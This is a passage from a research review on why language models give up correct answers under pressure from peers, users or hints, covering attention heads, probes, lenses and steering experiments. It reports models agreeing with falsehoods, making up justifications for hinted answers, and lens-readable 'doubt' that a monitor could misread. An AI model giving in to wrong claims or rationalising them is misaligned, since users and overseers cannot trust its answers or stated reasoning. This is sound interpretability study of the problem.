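Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, narrowed the search to single attention heads, using a persuasive passage in place of peers. In Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of Kumarappan and Mujoo's model, head 24 in layer 17 had by far the largest effect. It copies whichever option it attends to rather than working out an answer.

The head's output forms four separate clusters, one for each option. When persuasion succeeded, the output jumped from the cluster for the right option to the cluster for the wrong one, with little in between. This fits Hu and Qu's finding that models are usually confident in the wrong answer after a flip. Sun and colleagues also traced the change in the head's attention to heads in earlier layers, which read keywords in the passage and change the vectors of the option tokens. These changes determine which option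 head 24 attends to. A patch at the last position would miss this earlier processing.

The same head turned up with quite different prompts. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, used four kinds of cue that pointed to a wrong option:

- a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B"
- a fake earlier answer attributed to the model
- an irrelevant fact about the wrong option
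- a worked example that gave the same question a wrong answer

Resetting eight heads to the outputs they had without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of flips in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. In the two models where this was tested, resetting heads chosen using three kinds of cue also reversed 60% to 98% of the flips caused by the fourth kind. Llama's main head was again number 24 in layer 17. These heads carry an answer, unlike the heads in Pandey's work, which signal an error.

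The result supports the cue-following account, since an irrelevant fact and a user's opinion have little in common except the option they point to. But Gupta and colleagues did not test peers, and in the larger Qwen2.5-14B the top eight heads reversed only 44% of flips. In four of five models, disabling the best single head reduced flips barely more than disabling a random one, so no single head is essential.

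The heads also matter much less when the model answers in its own words. On open trivia questions, resetting them reversed 15.6% of flips in Gemma-2-2b and 7.1% in Llama. In Llama, the best random set of heads reversed 5.4%. The heads may therefore have more to do with choosing an answer letter than with agreeing.

Evidence from prompts without any cue supports the same conclusion. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3.1, Olmo and Qwen 2.5 models answer multiple-choice questions. They moved the correct option to a different letter and patched vectors between the two versions of the prompt. Attention in one to three middle layers selected the letter, and in Olmo 7B a single head in layer 24 did so.

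Layers 14 to 18 may thus determine which letter Llama outputs for any multiple-choice question, with or without peers. In that case, "overturned" is slightly misleading, because the peers' answer may not replace any earlier answer of Llama's. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* suggests the same about a user's opinion.

### Why studies name different layers

Kumarappan and Mujoo contrast their middle-layer result with that of Wang and colleagues, who describe agreement with a user's opinion as a late-layer effect. The two studies used the same Llama model, and their measurements differ less than the terms "middle" and "late" suggest. When Wang and colleagues tracked the answer options with the logit lens, the runs with and without the user's opinion diverged at layers 16 to 19, and the user's answer became dominant at about layer 19.

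The "late" label also rests on another measure, how much the user's opinion changes the model's predictions over its whole vocabulary. This change peaked at layer 32, and patching there cut agreement with the user by 36%. But layer 32 is the last layer, and the model computes its output directly from that layer's vector. A patch there would change the answer regardless of the layer at which the opinion had taken effect.

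A third study, *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), added hints such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B" after the options in medical exam questions. The hinted letter stayed ahead of the right one from layer 17 onward in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 29 in Qwen3-8B.

For Llama models, the studies compare as follows.

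| Study | Source of the wrong answer | Method | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | Three peers | Patching the last position | 14–18 |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | Three peers | Logit lens | 17 |
| Wang and colleagues | A user's opinion | Logit lens | 16–19 |
| Wang and colleagues | A user's opinion | Largest change in all predictions | 32 |
| Joswin and colleagues | A physician's hint | Logit lens | 17 |
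| Sun and colleagues | A persuasive passage | Patching single heads | 17 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Four kinds of cue | Resetting one attention layer | 17 |

The only outlier comes from a different measure. The layer does vary between models, and it seems to be a property of the model. When Gupta and colleagues reset one attention layer at a time, the most effective layer was 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and 28 in Gemma-2-9B. Joswin and colleagues had placed the crossover at the same layers, using different prompts and a different method. Wiegreffe and colleagues likewise found that the important layers differed between models but hardly changed between question sets.

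Different methods can still give very different layers for the same model. For Gemma-2-9B, Kumarappan and Mujoo's logit-lens analysis found that the answer was overturned at layer 10 rather than 28. Their rule requires the wrong letter to lead by a small margin for only three layers in a row, so an early fluctuation can satisfy it, whereas Joswin and colleagues required the lead to last.

The layer where the answer changes appears to depend on the task. When a user flatly asserted a wrong answer, Kumarappan and Mujoo's lens showed the change in Llama at layer 27 for humanities questions and layer 16 for questions involving calculation. But the assertion flipped 44.0% of the humanities answers and 65.5% of the calculation answers. An average over all questions tends to cross over later when fewer of them flip, so the difference in layers may also come from the method. Patching on the calculation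 questions again indicated layers 14 to 18.

For multiple-choice questions, then, the differences mostly reflect the model and the method, but other tasks could give different results. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared agreement with a user on factual matters and on matters of opinion. Llama-3.1-8B represented the two more separately than Gemma-3-12B did, so a result about facts in Llama may not extend to matters of opinion.

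The results conflict more seriously on authority. In Wang and colleagues' tests, whether users called themselves beginners or experts changed the agreement rate by at most 4.4 points in any model. In Joswin and colleagues' tests, a physician's wrong hint cut Llama's accuracy to 15%, while the same hint from a first-year medical student lowered it far less. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) supports the second result. In all five open-weight models it tested, a hedged note caused the fewest flips and a note citing a verified source caused the most, although both named the same wrong answer.

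Differences between the prompts may explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues had users state their own expertise before the question, while Joswin and colleagues reported a third person's view after the options. Users' claims about their own expertise may have little effect on a model's answer, or the position of the hint may matter, but neither study varied both.

### Models without training on human ratings

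Kumarappan and Mujoo tested whether this kind of agreement comes from tuning models on human ratings, as many researchers think. They compared tuned versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen with the base versions, which have learned only to predict the next token in text. They tested each pair with three kinds of peer message, using only questions that both versions answered confidently. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, the base model changed its answer at least as often as the tuned model.

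Both exceptions were Mistral, whose base version still flipped 58% and 96% of the time. In one condition, tuning even lowered Qwen's flip rate, from 92.0% to 37.9%. In that condition, the peers' answers appeared in the assistant role, as if Qwen had written them itself.

Gupta and colleagues add that the result depends on the prompt format. In chat format, four of their six base models rarely answered correctly even without a cue, which left few correct answers to flip and made tuning look like the cause of flips. In plain text, tuning significantly reduced flips in four of the six model families. The heads also seem to predate tuning, since copying the base model's weights for these heads into two tuned models barely changed how often those models flipped.

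Later training still has an effect. Training base Llama on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, made it follow cues in chat format as often as a fully tuned model. The final stage of reinforcement learning then increased the influence of cues in 12 of 13 tests, though usually by less than 0.08 in probability. That stage rewarded answers that a program could check, so a desire for human approval does not obviously explain the increase.

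Given these results, training on human ratings is unlikely to be the main cause of flips, at least in small open models. Kumaran and colleagues had also suspected it as a cause.

### Unanimity, the closing line and one dissenter

Kumarappan and Mujoo also varied how many peers were wrong. When a user message contained four peers' answers, three wrong peers flipped only 12.75% of the model's answers, while four flipped 80.25%. With five or six peers, the flip rate also jumped when all of them were wrong. When the peers' answers were in the assistant role, a wrong majority was enough, with three wrong peers out of four flipping 60.25%.

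The jump depends partly on how the prompt ends. Without the words "The correct answer is (", three wrong peers out of four flipped 36.25% of answers, and all four flipped 68.00%. Unanimity still mattered, but the increase was less abrupt than with those words.

Most of the effect of three unanimous peers came from the closing line. The researchers removed the peers' names and tried different closing lines, in which X stands for the wrong letter.

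| Closing line | Three arguments for X in the prompt? | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 35.75% |
| "Another AI model said the answer is X." | Yes | 40.25% |
| "100 out of 100 sources say the answer is X." | Yes | 64.75% |
| "The correct answer is X." | Yes | 69.75% |
| "All three perspectives above agree the answer is X." | Yes | 81.00% |
| "Three models agree the answer is X." | No | 30.25% |
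| "The correct answer is X." | No | 64.00% |

Kumarappan and Mujoo attribute the rise from 35.75% to 81.00% to the claim of consensus. They suggest that the claim works best when it matches what the prompt contains, which would explain why claiming 100 sources persuades less than claiming three. But their prompts allow a simpler explanation for much of the rise. In the version without a closing line, they had also removed the words "The answer is X" from the start of each argument. The closing line therefore stated the letter explicitly again as well as claiming agreement.

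The bare statement "The correct answer is X" raised the flip rate by 34 points, and adding a claim that everyone agreed raised it by only about 11 more. Without any arguments, the bare statement still flipped 64.00% of answers, more than a user who insisted on the same letter. Hu and Qu found a similar result when they deleted the speakers.

A single correct peer had a larger effect than any change of wording. When one of the three peers argued for the right answer, flips fell from 75.75% to 5.25%, a larger proportional drop than a truthful partner produced in Asch's experiments. The correct peer helped less when the peers' messages appeared in the assistant role (97.75% to 24.50%) or as tool output (97.75% to 44.25%).

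The dissenter may reduce flips partly by breaking the claim of unanimity, but that can't explain the whole effect, because three wrong arguments without any closing line still flipped 35.75% of answers. The dissenter also puts the right letter into the prompt, where the model can copy it. Consistent with copying, a dissenter who only disagreed and named the right answer, without giving reasons, still reduced flips to 13.25%.

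Patching shows that the dissenter's effect reaches the last position in the same layers as the peers' effect. On 50 questions, Kumarappan and Mujoo took vectors at layers 14 to 18 from runs with a dissenter and put them into runs with unanimous wrong peers, which raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.176 to 0.599. This gain was about 73% of the gain from vectors computed without any peers.

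### What a probe below chance shows

In runs with peers, Kumarappan and Mujoo's frozen probe at the last layer identified the correct letter only 18.75% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing.

The probe cannot show whether the right answer had gone from the network. The model answered every training question correctly, so the correct letter was always also the letter it was about to give, and the probe could have learned to read either one. The two differed only when peers changed the model's answer, and the probe's accuracy was then close to the share of answers that had not flipped. It was right 63.0% of the time when 35.75% of answers flipped, and 1.5% of the time when 97.75% flipped. If the probe mostly reads the coming output, it adds little to what the output already shows. The right answer could remain in a form that the probe never learned to recognise, such as the phrase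 "a good will" instead of the letter D.

Joswin and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the hint erases the model's knowledge. In Gemma-2-9B, their frozen probes fell from above 90% accuracy to about 5% on flipped questions. However, they had selected those questions because the model's output was wrong, so any probe that follows the output would score near zero. They also argue that the answer had not merely moved to a different format, because a non-linear probe failed as well. But that probe, too, was trained only on runs without hints, so it could not have learned a new format.

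Patching also does not settle whether the right answer, D, survives in the run with peers. Patching at layer 18 restores D because the researcher inserts a vector from another run in which the model was going to answer D. This would work equally well if the run with peers contained no trace of D.

In another experiment, on 50 questions, Kumarappan and Mujoo kept more of the original state. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits an activation vector into many separate features. At layer 19, they reset the 100 features that the peers had changed most, giving each the average value it had in runs without peers.

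| Features reset | Probability of the peers' wrong answer | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Those that the peers had strengthened | −2.3 points | +0.3 points |
| Those that the peers had suppressed | −15.6 points | +1.8 points |
| Both kinds | −21.9 points | +3.5 points |

The suppressed features clearly matter more, which is the researchers' main evidence for suppression. Yet restoring them mostly helped the other two wrong options. If the right letter had still been a strong second choice, it should have gained the most. This is modest evidence for replacement, at least of the letter at that position and layer.

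The effect is only modest because the reset values were averages over many questions, and an average does not indicate which letter is right for a particular one. Most of the main suppressed features responded to humanities questions in general. Joswin and colleagues found the same limit when they tried to reproduce flips. Adding the change that a hint had caused on a particular question reproduced 63% to 82% of the flips, but adding the average change over all questions reproduced at most 7%.

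An example from Joswin and colleagues' paper also counts against complete erasure. They asked Gemma-2-9B to reason aloud about the urine values of a man with diabetes who had gone three days without insulin. It correctly reasoned that bicarbonate would be low, with or without a physician's wrong hint, but with the hint it then chose the option that listed bicarbonate as high. The model could still work out the physiology even though it no longer chose the right letter. In other cases, its reasoning changed too, and it made up a justification for the hinted answer.

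## What can still be read from a model that has given in

A frozen probe for answer letters cannot detect reasoning like Gemma-2-9B's about bicarbonate. Several researchers have therefore looked for other information inside models that give in, such as an intermediate step towards the right answer or a signal that the proposed answer is wrong.

Ni and Zou also began with the answer letter. To test their method, they needed cases in which a model's stated answer was known to differ from its own, so they had a coordinator tell the model which letter to report regardless of what it would have answered. At the layer they had fixed in advance, the model's own letter ranked first in 0 of these 1,000 control cases. When models gave in to peers, the original letter ranked first only about 6% of the time. That low figure can't show that the peers had really persuaded the models, because the method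 failed to find the model's own letter even in the control cases.

### A premise that nobody states

Ni and Zou then tested two-hop facts. In their Sagrada Familia example, a model has to get from the landmark to Spain, which is the unstated middle step, and then from Spain to its capital, Madrid. The model first completes the sentence alone. Three scripted peers then say the answer is Rome, which is the right answer to a similar question about a landmark in Italy, and the model completes the sentence again.

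Nobody in the conversation mentions Spain, so if Spain is still readable when the model is about to write "Rome", the model cannot have copied it from the prompt. That result would also rule out the main weakness of the frozen probes, that the reading simply follows the coming output.

The facts came from a collection of 45,595 two-hop statements, with a few handwritten items about capitals. For each model, Ni and Zou kept only the facts for which it could complete both hops and the combined statement, which were between 3.2% and 9.2% of the collection. They used one set of facts to choose the layers, categories and hypotheses, and recorded these choices before running the test on another set. The four models were Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-E4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

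The Sagrada Familia question is easy to follow but not typical of the results. Three of the four models never gave in on questions about capitals, so most of the evidence comes from questions about people's birth cities and about universities.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Ni and Zou looked for "Spain" with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Unlike the logit lens, this lens translates a middle layer's vector into the last layer's format before decoding it.

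A small change to the vector at one layer changes the last layer's vector at the same position and at every later one. A matrix of partial derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes how. Gurnee and colleagues compute this matrix over a thousand ordinary texts and average it over texts and positions:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

They then apply it to the vector h that they want to read:

token scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

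W is the matrix the model uses to turn its last vector into a score for each token, and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. Without J, the formula is the logit lens. The averaging matters because a derivative from a single text would mix what the vector represents with how the model uses it in that text. The average gives the words that the vector tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts.

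Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts like this one, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new middle step in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is rare evidence from inside closed models, though it involves no disagreement.

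The same paper shows that a readable word may have no effect on the task. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language or only continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the language the model named, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

### How much of the premise survives

Ni and Zou score the premise by its rank among all 128,256 to 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary. At each chosen layer, they check whether a token for "Spain" is in the top 100. They also check for a control entity, such as another country, that belongs to an unrelated fact and appears nowhere in the conversation. The score is the share of layers where the premise is in the top 100 minus the share where the control is. If Spain is in the top 100 in seven of eight layers and the control in none, the score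 is 0.875.

In the main test, the model's first answer stayed in the conversation. A follow-up test replaced it with "(answer submitted)". The scores below cover only cases where the model gave in.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Premise score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
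| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

With the first answer visible, the premise was clearly readable in three models and almost absent in Llama. A model that can see its own "Madrid" might infer Spain from it, but the follow-up rules this out because the premise was readable in all four models with the answer hidden. It was also readable in all four when the model had not answered before hearing from the peers, with scores from 0.21 to 0.50.

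A model can therefore work out "Spain" from the question while it is about to write "Rome". This differs a little from the usual picture of override, in which a model keeps its first answer but states another. Here, the model may simply get "Spain" by reading the question again.

Hiding the first answer made Qwen3.5-4B give in on 89% of questions instead of 8%. Kumaran and colleagues had found that an older Gemma model was also more likely to keep its answer when it could see it. Llama gave in less often when its answer was hidden. The two score columns in the table are not directly comparable, because hiding the answer changed which questions the models gave in on. On the questions where Qwen3.5-4B gave in both times, hiding its answer lowered the score by 0.44, so part of its high score depended on seeing "Madrid". For Llama, hiding the answer raised the score by 0.23, and it is unclear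 why a visible correct answer should make the premise harder to read.

The premise survived only in part when a model gave in. Ni and Zou compared each case of giving in with a run on the same question in which the peers had agreed with the model. Giving in reduced the score to 89% of its value in the agreeing run for Qwen3.5-4B, 52% for Qwen3.6-27B, 28% for Gemma and 6% for Llama. This looks like a mixture of override and replacement that varies by model. However, some of the loss may come from the peers' text itself rather than from giving in. In Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, the score fell about as much when a peer agreed with the right answer but mentioned another middle step.

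Models that gave in also represented the middle step behind the peers' answer more than models that had only heard the wrong answer mentioned. But the peers' answer usually did not imply one particular middle step. A birth country, for instance, fits many cities. In the few available cases where the answer did imply one, as Rome implies Italy, there was almost no difference. Ni and Zou therefore do not claim that the models worked out a reason for the peers' answer.

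How often the models gave in depended heavily on how the peers argued. When the peers said that the landmark was in Italy and that Italy's capital was Rome, Llama gave in 97% of the time. When they correctly placed it in Spain but said that Spain's capital was Rome, Llama gave in 8% of the time. Qwen3.6-27B's rates were 49% and 6%, while Gemma still gave in to the second argument 24% of the time. Both arguments put the same wrong answer in the prompt, so the simplest cue-following account does not explain the difference. But the messages also differed in length and content, and the second kind included the correct premise.

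### How strong the trace is

A place in the top 100 of a vocabulary of well over 100,000 tokens is far from chance, but it doesn't make "Spain" one of the model's leading candidates. The scores depend heavily on this cutoff:

| Model (first answer visible) | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
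| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Ni and Zou loosened their cutoff from 10 to 100 before running any final test, because no layer of Qwen3.5-4B passed the stricter one on their development facts. Without a cutoff, the premise still ranked above the control in all four models, so the trace is real in each, though mostly faint. The premise typically ranked higher by a factor of about 25 in Qwen3.5-4B and 3 to 7 in the others.

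The choice of lens matters less than the main results suggest. With the top-100 cutoff, the logit lens scored at most 0.06 on the same cases. But for Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, the researchers had picked layers where the Jacobian lens did better on the development facts, which favours that lens. When they compared ranks directly, the Jacobian lens's advantage disappeared in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly reversed in Gemma. The trace also appears there in the logit lens, but further down its list.

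Another control shows that the premise score can fall without any change of view. A coordinator required every model to state a set wrong answer regardless of what it believed, without trying to persuade it, and almost all complied. The score fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other three, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 when the models had answered alone. It drops because a model that has been told what to write does not need to work out the country.

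Llama's score of 0.03 is therefore weak evidence for replacement, because Llama may only have copied the peers' answer without working on the question. The higher scores are informative because they suggest that the other models still processed the question when they gave in and did not treat the peers' answer as an instruction.

### Whether the premise can bring the answer back

Ni and Zou next tested whether a stronger premise would restore the right answer. In models that had given in, they added the lens direction for the original middle step ("Spain") to the vector at the last position of the prompt, one layer at a time. They checked whether the most likely next token became the start of the original answer ("Madrid").

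Adding the direction for the answer itself raised the share of restored answers in every model, from at most 4% to between 66% and 98%. Adding the direction for the premise worked only in the two Qwen models. It restored 41% of answers in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B, while the direction for an unrelated entity restored 8% and 9%. In Gemma, the premise direction restored at most 4%, no more than the unrelated direction did, and in Llama none.

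The researchers picked the best strength after seeing the results, and for Qwen3.6-27B the margins of error for the premise and the unrelated entity touch. The test shows that the Qwen models can still get from Spain to Madrid when a researcher strengthens "Spain", but not that the faint trace already present had any influence. Gemma's premise was about as readable as Qwen3.6-27B's, so readability did not predict which model would respond.

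The trace fades when the disagreement continues. Among the 49 cases in which Qwen3.5-4B gave in at every round, the score fell from 0.86 in the first round with peers to 0.54 in the third.

### Latent votes in a free debate

If models keep a trace of the right answer, a group might be more accurate when its votes are based on what its members represent internally instead of the answers they give. Ni and Zou tested this by having three copies of each model debate up to 400 facts, without scripted peers. Each copy's "latent vote" was the candidate answer that ranked best in the Jacobian lens across the chosen layers. The table gives the accuracy of the most common vote after one round of discussion.

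| Model | Stated votes | Latent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76% | 71% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 81% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 69% |

In the first round, latent votes were no more accurate than stated answers in any model, and in three models this remained true for the rest of the debate. In Qwen3.6-27B, however, stated accuracy fell to 30% in the second round and was 44% in the third, while the accuracy of latent votes stayed between 66% and 69%. Ni and Zou could not explain the drop, but conformity did not cause it. Of the 648 copies that had been right after the first round, 414 switched to an answer that no peer had given and only 2 adopted a peer's answer.

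These votes rank whole answers, so they don't use the premise that the main experiment had found. They also count every copy, and most copies in a free debate never give in to a wrong peer. Only Llama gave in on known facts often enough to examine, in 29 cases. Its premise score in those cases was 0.20, well above the 0.03 it had with scripted peers in the main test, so that near-zero score does not carry over to every kind of disagreement.

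### A signal that the user is wrong

A model might no longer represent "Madrid" or "Spain" but still represent "Rome" as wrong. Pandey looks for such an error signal in attention heads, but tests pressure from a user rather than from peers.

Pandey used two kinds of prompt about trivia questions. In one, a user says "I believe the answer is" such-and-such and asks "Am I correct?" In the other, the model has to say whether a statement is true or false. Each kind comes in a version with a wrong answer and a version with a right one. For every attention head, Pandey measured how much its contribution to the residual stream changed between the two versions:

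importance = length of (average output with wrong answers − average output with right answers)

This gives one ranking of heads for the user's beliefs and another for isolated statements, each based on different trivia questions. Pandey then took the top √N heads from each ranking, where N is the total number of heads, and counted how many appeared in both. With that cutoff, chance alone would produce an overlap of about one head.

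Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and 13 of the top 15 were the same for the two correctness tasks. The overlap was 57 of 72 in Llama-3.1-70B and 16 of 40 in Phi-4, the lowest share among the twelve models. The median was 67%. Heads that respond to any kind of judgement explain part of the overlap, since unrelated tasks such as classifying sentiment also produced four to seven times the overlap expected by chance. The overlap between the two correctness tasks was mostly larger than that.

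A head can appear in both rankings without carrying the same signal in both tasks. When users stated opinions with no right answer, many of the same heads were active again, but they wrote in an unrelated direction. For factual claims, the directions were moderately to strongly aligned, with an average cosine between 0.43 and 0.81 depending on the model (1 would mean identical directions). When Pandey instead ranked heads by the causal effect of patching each one, 10 of the top 15 still matched across tasks in Gemma-2-2B, but only 3 of 15 did in Llama-3.1-8B.

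In the best-known result, switching off the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false claims from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy on isolated statements (69% to 70%). The heads evidently help the model resist a user who is wrong. But if they were its only means of detecting errors, switching them off should also have made it worse at judging isolated statements. They look more like part of how the model gets from detecting an error to disagreeing with the user.

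The result also changes direction between models. In Qwen3-8B, switching off the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points. Its accuracy at judging isolated statements true or false stayed at 50%, but that is no better than guessing, so there was no ability to preserve.

The error signal supports Pandey's override account only if it is present in the cases where the model agrees. Gemma-2-2B agreed with only 28% of false claims, so averages over all of them mostly describe cases where it resisted. Qwen3-8B is a better test because it agreed with the user every time. A probe that Pandey trained to tell wrong user beliefs from right ones also separated false statements from true ones in this model, with an AUROC of 0.85. This is good evidence that Qwen3-8B represents the error and still agrees.

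The evidence on timing is harder to interpret. Pandey used the logit lens to compare runs in which the model agreed with runs in which it resisted. In Gemma-2-2B, the two differed most at layer 19 of 26 and less at the end. Pandey interprets this as late layers overriding an earlier judgment. But if the model had registered the error equally in both kinds of run, they should have looked alike until the override. The large gap at layer 19 suggests that they already differed before any override.

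### The signal after training against agreement

Pandey examined what happens to the heads when developers make a model agree less often with users who are wrong. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has the same original weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer final training. Between the two versions, agreement with false claims fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 changed only from 57 to 51.

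Pandey also removed a direction from the residual stream, the one that separates wrong user beliefs from right ones. Agreement then rose by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 points in the newer one. So the newer model seems to rely more on that direction when it resists, although its agreement also had more room to rise.

A controlled experiment on smaller models found similar results. Pandey trained Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B on 1,000 pairs of replies, in which the preferred reply corrected users who were wrong and confirmed those who were right. Agreement with false claims fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. The AUROC of a probe trained on user beliefs and tested on isolated statements hardly changed (0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral, and 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma). Training on the same prompts with shuffled preferences also had almost no effect on the probe's AUROC.

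So training changed how often the models agreed but left the signal that probes read mostly unchanged. This fits the override account, in which the model already has information about the error and only that information's influence on the answer has to change. But a stable probe result shows only that right and wrong claims remain separable, which might also be true in a model that didn't use the difference.

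Training can also remove signs that a model detects an error. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* counted how often words related to falsity appeared in the Jacobian lens while a model worked with a false statement. In the original model, these words appeared much more often than they did for prompts without a false statement. In a model trained to accept statements inside a special tag, they appeared about as often for false statements in the tag as for true ones. The lens may have missed a signal in some other form, but the result shows that a model can agree with a falsehood without the lens detecting doubt. No experiment has yet produced this effect with peers alone.

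### Rejected when checked, adopted when used

Kawada and Kellis used logic puzzles to show that models adopt almost all of the wrong answers that they reject when asked to check them. Each puzzle lists conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the model has to set every letter to true or false so that all the conditions hold. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the list.

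Twelve open models each did three separate tasks: solve the puzzle, judge a proposed solution, and solve the puzzle after a user or a tool had proposed a solution. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-32B rejected all 2,287 wrong solutions as a judge but adopted them all when solving the puzzle.

This apparent case of pure override depends on the models having had room to write out their working when they checked the solutions. When they had to judge in one word, Llama-3.1-70B's rejection rate fell from 97.2% to 0.2%. Some other models still rejected most wrong solutions in one word, but across wrong and valid solutions together, ten of the twelve models judged no better than chance.

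Most of these models could therefore judge a whole solution reliably only by working through it, which they seldom did when someone proposed an answer. On related problems in physics and biology, models had room for up to 4,096 tokens of working before they answered, but ten of the twelve used a median of 33 or fewer. A model that never ran the check had no verdict to override. Gemma-4-31B, which did use the room, adopted wrong answers 45% of the time when its working was shortest and 21% when it was longest. With no room to work, it adopted them 93% of the time.

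The internal experiments, which use arithmetic, come closer to testing override. The right answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127. A proposed answer of 137 has the right last digit, while 138 doesn't, so a model can reject 138 without doing the whole sum. A probe could tell from the activations whether the last digit was right, scoring 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.75 in Gemma-4-E4B, with guessing near 0.47. Steering this signal changed only Gemma's answers, so Llama made no use of it even though the probe could read it slightly better there.

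Kawada and Kellis then asked whether the Jacobian lens can read the part of the vector that decides the answer. On 60 problems where Llama sometimes adopted a wrong proposed value, they replaced its vectors with those from runs in which it had not adopted that value. They replaced the whole vector, only the part that the lens can express as a small set of words, or only the remainder.

| Part replaced | Llama-3.1-8B: adopts the proposed value | Qwen3-8B: adopts the proposed value |
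|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Whole vector | 0% | 21.7% |
| Part readable with the lens | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Remainder | 0% | 25.0% |

The readable part made no difference in either model, even though in Llama it contained words such as "but", "incorrectly" and "instead". A monitor that looked for such words would have found apparent doubt that had no influence on the answer.

This seems to contradict the spider example, in which the readable part decided the answer, and the results for the Qwen models in Ni and Zou's injection test. But the tasks differ. A two-hop question requires an intermediate result that a later step can use, whereas a model can copy a number from its prompt without one. Gurnee and colleagues found that routine tasks often don't depend on the readable part, and adopting a proposed value may be one of them. The result also depends on the tool used to split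 the vectors. When Kawada and Kellis split Llama's vectors with a sparse autoencoder instead, the readable part accounted for 75% of the effect.

When the researchers asked Llama for a verdict before it answered, it called 58 of the 60 wrong values correct, so in most of these cases it did not override its own verdict. When they asked afterwards, it changed its verdict to match whatever answer they had made it give, so its later explanation can't be used to tell what had decided the answer.

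### The right answer as a word

Unlike these experiments, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) reads the right answer directly, using the Jacobian lens in Minerva-7B, a model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text. It tests 25 facts, with five prompts for each that frame the same falsehood differently. Minerva accepted 18 of the 25 falsehoods when the prompt took them for granted and asked about something else, but only one to four when the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth.

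In 25 of the cases where Minerva repeated the falsehood, the true word still ranked high in the lens. When the researchers removed the direction for the *false* word while the model generated its reply, it gave the correct answer in 11 of them. Removing a random direction, or the direction for an unrelated word, did not restore the correct answer in any case.

In those 11 cases, the model could still produce the right answer once the false word's direction was removed. That supports override, but it also fits cue-following, because removing that direction takes away much of what the prompt had supplied. The researchers also chose these cases because the true word was readable, so the result can't show how often it remains readable in general.

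Davide and Collovà contrast this with a linear probe that detected true statements with 77% accuracy. Removing the probe's direction did not restore any correct answers, which they take as evidence that the model does not use the information the probe detects. This evidence is weak because there is little reason to expect that removing a signal for truth would make a model more truthful, and strengthening the signal would be a better test.

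The table separates these results by the kind of information that the researchers tried to read.

| Information | Study and source of the wrong answer | Readable after the model gave in | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: its letter | Ni and Zou; peers | In about 6% of cases, with a method that failed its control | Not tested |
| Answer: the word itself | Davide and Collovà; a falsehood in the prompt | Yes, in 25 cases selected for this | Removing the false word restored the right answer in 11 |
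| Error signal: a false claim | Pandey; a user | Yes in Qwen3-8B, which always agreed; less certain elsewhere | Switching off the heads raised agreement in Gemma-2-2B and lowered it in Qwen3-8B |
| Error signal: a wrong last digit | Kawada and Kellis; a user or a tool | Readable in Llama and Gemma, though not tested only on adopted answers | Steering changed Gemma's answers but not Llama's |
| Premise: the unstated middle step | Ni and Zou; peers | Yes in all four models with the first answer hidden, and clearly in three with it visible | Strengthening it restored some answers in the two Qwen models only |

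## What models answer when their peers cannot see

Researchers can ask a model for its answer privately, keeping the reply hidden from its peers. If the model agreed with them only because they could see its answer, it should now go back to the right one. Unlike the search for "Spain", this test doesn't require access to activations, so it also works on closed models.

### More false answers in private than in public

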